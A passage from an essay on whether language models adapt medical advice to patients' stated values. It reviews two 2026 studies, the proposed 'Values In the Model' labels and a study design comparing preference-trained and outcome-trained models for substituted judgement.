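Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, tried this with four language models and two short cases from US care-coordination notes. One patient was having chemotherapy, and the other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder. Basu gave each model each case once with no stated preference and once with each of 12 statements, such as "Quality of life matters more than length of life", for a total of 104 trials. Each model rated how aggressive its own recommendation was, from 1 to 5, and Basu divided the change from the no-preference version by 4, the largest change the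 scale allows.

| Model | Rating with no stated preference | Average shift (0 to 1) | Statements that moved the rating the expected way |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.156 | 6 of 8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.177 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.130 | 5 of 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 0.274 | 8 of 8 |

The models reported acknowledging the patient's values in every trial that included a preference. Basu contrasts this with the modest shifts and warns that a reassuring explanation may hide advice that has barely changed. The warning is sensible, but the instructions told the models to integrate any preferences explicitly into their reasoning, so the perfect score for acknowledgement means little. (The paper also describes the shifts as 3% to 7% of the maximum, but its own figures of 0.5 to 1.1 points out of 4 come to 13% to 27%.)

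The shifts are also larger than they look. Basu didn't expect four of the 12 statements, on autonomy and the burden of treatment, to change how aggressive the advice was. And a model that starts at 2 can move down by only one point. If a model kept its rating for those four statements and moved to 1 or 5 for the other eight, its average shift would be 0.33, whatever its starting point. The observed shifts are roughly 40% to 80% of that.

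Moving the advice all the way toward a patient's stated values would not be right either, since someone with chest discomfort who wants to save money may still need a test. The experiment had no independent standard for how far the advice should have moved. It also relied on the models' own ratings, which no clinician checked, so a model could recommend the same treatment but rate it as less aggressive. Basu presents the study as a pilot and plans a larger one with blinded clinicians.

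Basu also tried six ways of prompting GPT-5.2 to focus more on values. The two best were asking it to score each option against the patient's values and to state its default leanings first. On a single case, each raised expected shifts from four in eight to five in eight, but neither gain was statistically significant.

Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, had models make choices instead of rating themselves. They wrote 50 dilemmas with the help of a language model, and physicians reviewed and often edited them. Each dilemma offered two medically reasonable options and stated what the patient or surrogate wanted. Twelve models answered each dilemma ten times, and 25 US physicians answered each one once.

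When the researchers reversed the value-laden sentences in a case, three leading models changed their decision 23% of the time. The models changed it 3% of the time when the researchers reran the original case, and less than 9% of the time when they reworded those sentences. So the models respond to values, not just to phrasing. But physicians didn't answer the reversed versions, so we can't tell whether 23% is too low.

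The models were also far more consistent than the physicians. On cases that divided the panel, a model usually gave the same recommendation nearly every time, even though its explanation typically mentioned values on both sides. Chandak and colleagues used the choices to estimate how much weight each model gave to autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and justice. The physicians as a group gave autonomy 43.7% of the weight, while GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro gave it only 6.1% to 12.8%.

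Those percentages depend on judgements about which values each option serves. When other physicians repeated those judgements, the top-ranked value stayed the same for only six of the 12 models, although the models that differed most from the physicians were mostly the same ones. The physicians were volunteers, mainly from academic hospitals, and patients might weigh the four values differently.

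Both studies tested models that companies have since replaced, and Chandak and colleagues caution that their results apply only to the versions they tested. They also leave open whether a model can adopt a particular patient's values on request, as Ruth and Martin would need.

### Labels that disclose a model's default values

The RAISE Symposium, a meeting on responsible AI in healthcare, has proposed "Values In the Model" labels, similar to nutrition labels on food. According to Basu, they would disclose a system's default values in allocating resources, including any influence from the seller's business model, and in treating individual patients, such as how it weighs length of life against quality of life. Testers would gather the evidence by giving each system cases where values conflict. They would have to keep replacing the cases, because published ones tend to end up in new models'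 training data.

A single score for aggressiveness would be misleading. GPT-5.2 rated its default advice 4 out of 5 in Basu's heart case and 3 in the cancer case, so a label showing the average of 3.5 would describe neither. One case in each specialty is also too few to describe the model's advice in cardiology or oncology generally.

A model's default also needs to be compared with people's judgments. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) found that language models put equal distribution of resources above benefit to the patient, but clinicians and families had not yet been given the same cases. A hospital that read this finding on a model's label couldn't tell whether its own patients would agree.

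Labels could help hospitals choose a system, but they would help patients less. Chandak and colleagues point out that a patient who dislikes one doctor's priorities can see another doctor, while a hospital that uses one model exposes every patient to the same priorities. The label should therefore also report how much the model's advice changes when a patient states different values. For a preference predictor, it should state the training target, how recent the training labels are, whether the people who supplied them knew the odds, and how often the model makes each kind of mistake.

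### A study to compare the training targets

None of these tests compares preference labels, outcome labels and a combination of the two on the same patients. The design proposed below would make that comparison.

1. Several hospitals enrol 5,000 adults who have capacity but are seriously ill or about to have major surgery. Researchers collect their medical records and a short questionnaire about what they value.
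2. A trained clinician explains the likely results of treatment. Each patient then decides about several realistic situations, including whether to try a treatment for a limited time. Researchers vary the wording at random and repeat some questions two weeks later to measure consistency. A relative separately predicts the answers.
3. Researchers follow everyone for a year. They record survival, disability, treatments and the reasons for stopping them. Survivors who can answer rate their lives and say whether they are glad they had the treatment.
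4. Using the first 4,000 patients, researchers train a preference model on the informed decisions and an outcome model on what happened afterwards. A combined model takes its probabilities from the outcome data and its utilities from the questionnaire. All three have access to the same facts about each patient.
5. Researchers test the models on the last 1,000 patients to enrol, alongside the relatives and the majority's answer to each question.

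The outcome model needs a rule for turning forecasts into recommendations, and researchers should choose this rule before they see any results. If the rule is to recommend the treatment with the highest expected rating, and death is rated 0, the scale needs negative ratings to represent Martin's view that some lives are worse than death. Researchers should also test every model without the questionnaire, since most emergency patients won't have filled one in.

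Researchers would then test how often the models match patients' informed earlier decisions, which would be available even for patients who later died. They would separately test how well the models predict later ratings, which only some survivors can give. Researchers should not average the two scores, because that would hide the question of whose judgement counts.

The preference model will probably do best on earlier decisions and the outcome model on later ratings, since each was trained on labels of that kind. Each model's score on the other test would be more informative. Suppose always giving the majority's answer matches 65% of earlier decisions, while the preference model matches 76%, the outcome model 66% and the combined model 75%. Outcome labels alone would then be almost useless for substituted judgement, but adding them to preferences would lower accuracy by only one percentage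 point. If a new therapy had improved the odds before the last 1,000 patients enrolled, the combined model might even be the most accurate, because its developers could update the forecasts without collecting new decisions.

Researchers could also swap the questionnaire answers of two patients with similar medical facts. A model that follows values should often swap its recommendations too.

Patients later rate only the treatment they had, so however many ratings researchers collect, they can't tell from them whether a patient would have been happier with the other treatment. Where doctors are unsure which of two drugs or operations is better, researchers could ask patients to accept random assignment and compare the two groups' ratings, but they couldn't do that with life support.

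There would also be few patients most like Ms. P. If 10% of the test group lost capacity and later recovered enough to answer, that would be 100 people, and a measured accuracy of 70% would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Reducing the margin to three points would take about 900 such patients, or a test group of roughly 9,000.
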